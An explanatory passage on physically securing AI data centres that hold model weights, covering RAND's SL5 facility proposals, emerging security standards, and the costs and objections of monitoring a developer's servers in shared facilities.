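A developer with its own building could choose the guards, own the cameras and keep the door records. It could also inspect the site during construction, when hidden rooms and cable routes are easier to find. But it would then face threats from its own managers, builders and equipment suppliers instead of from a provider's executive. Apple owns data centres but also uses other companies' buildings and, since 2026, Google's cloud, so renting is apparently worthwhile even for a company with that much money and control.

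The physical measures RAND listed in 2024 become harder to apply in a shared building as the security level rises. Many providers can keep visitor logs, but supervising everyone who enters, as SL5 requires, is much easier in a separate site. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with the system divided into isolated parts and data diodes that let information travel in only one direction. RAND considers the necessary technology available now and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes.

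Such a facility would be inconvenient for an ordinary AI service. RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access narrow its use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar design, which has few people on site, strict limits on what enters and no networking, and tolerates delays and intermittent service. A public chatbot could hardly operate like this, but a developer might keep its most dangerous model in such a building and serve weaker ones elsewhere.

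Developers can't yet require a provider to meet an established standard for all this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified facilities. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI developers and data-centre operators, are helping to develop an SL5 standard. A NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) included talks on that work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and gaps, with comments due by September 25.

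### Costs and objections

Cankaya thinks that, to be politically and commercially acceptable, a monitoring system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the 400 servers in the hall cost $300,000 each, or $120 million in total, these limits would be $12 million and $1.2 million. He also wants the system to work with existing AI hardware and take weeks or months to deploy, but he hasn't shown that anyone can build it within either limit.

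A single guard post could use up the smaller budget of $1.2 million in less than two and a half years. Staffing it around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, which would cost $500,000 a year at a hypothetical $100,000 each. For a developer with only eight such servers, that would be about 21% of the hardware's price every year.

The developer would lose little server time by waiting for an inspector before each repair. If 20 of the 400 servers needed opening each year and each waited a day, the loss would be about 0.014% of annual server time, and a 15-day wait would raise it to about 0.2%. The loss could be much larger if many servers failed together or one missing server stopped a job that used hundreds. The provider might also have to keep a technician waiting until the inspector arrived.

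Other customers may object if monitoring shows who visits their equipment or how their servers behave. Putting the developer's servers in a separate hall largely solves this for cameras, but entrances, loading docks and network rooms often remain shared. The developer could receive records only for its own hall and let an independent inspector examine the shared areas, but the developer would then have to trust the inspector's account of those areas.

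Every inspector, camera reviewer and guard also learns something about the site's defences. Someone who knows which racks hold weights and when inspections happen could sell that information to a burglar. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The developer could also divide the knowledge so that the person who chooses which servers to test doesn't know the camera positions, and the person who reviews the video doesn't know what each server runs.

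Few developers have the bargaining power to demand any of this. The others would probably have to wait for a provider to offer an inspected hall as a standard product, where they could share an inspector and split the cost.
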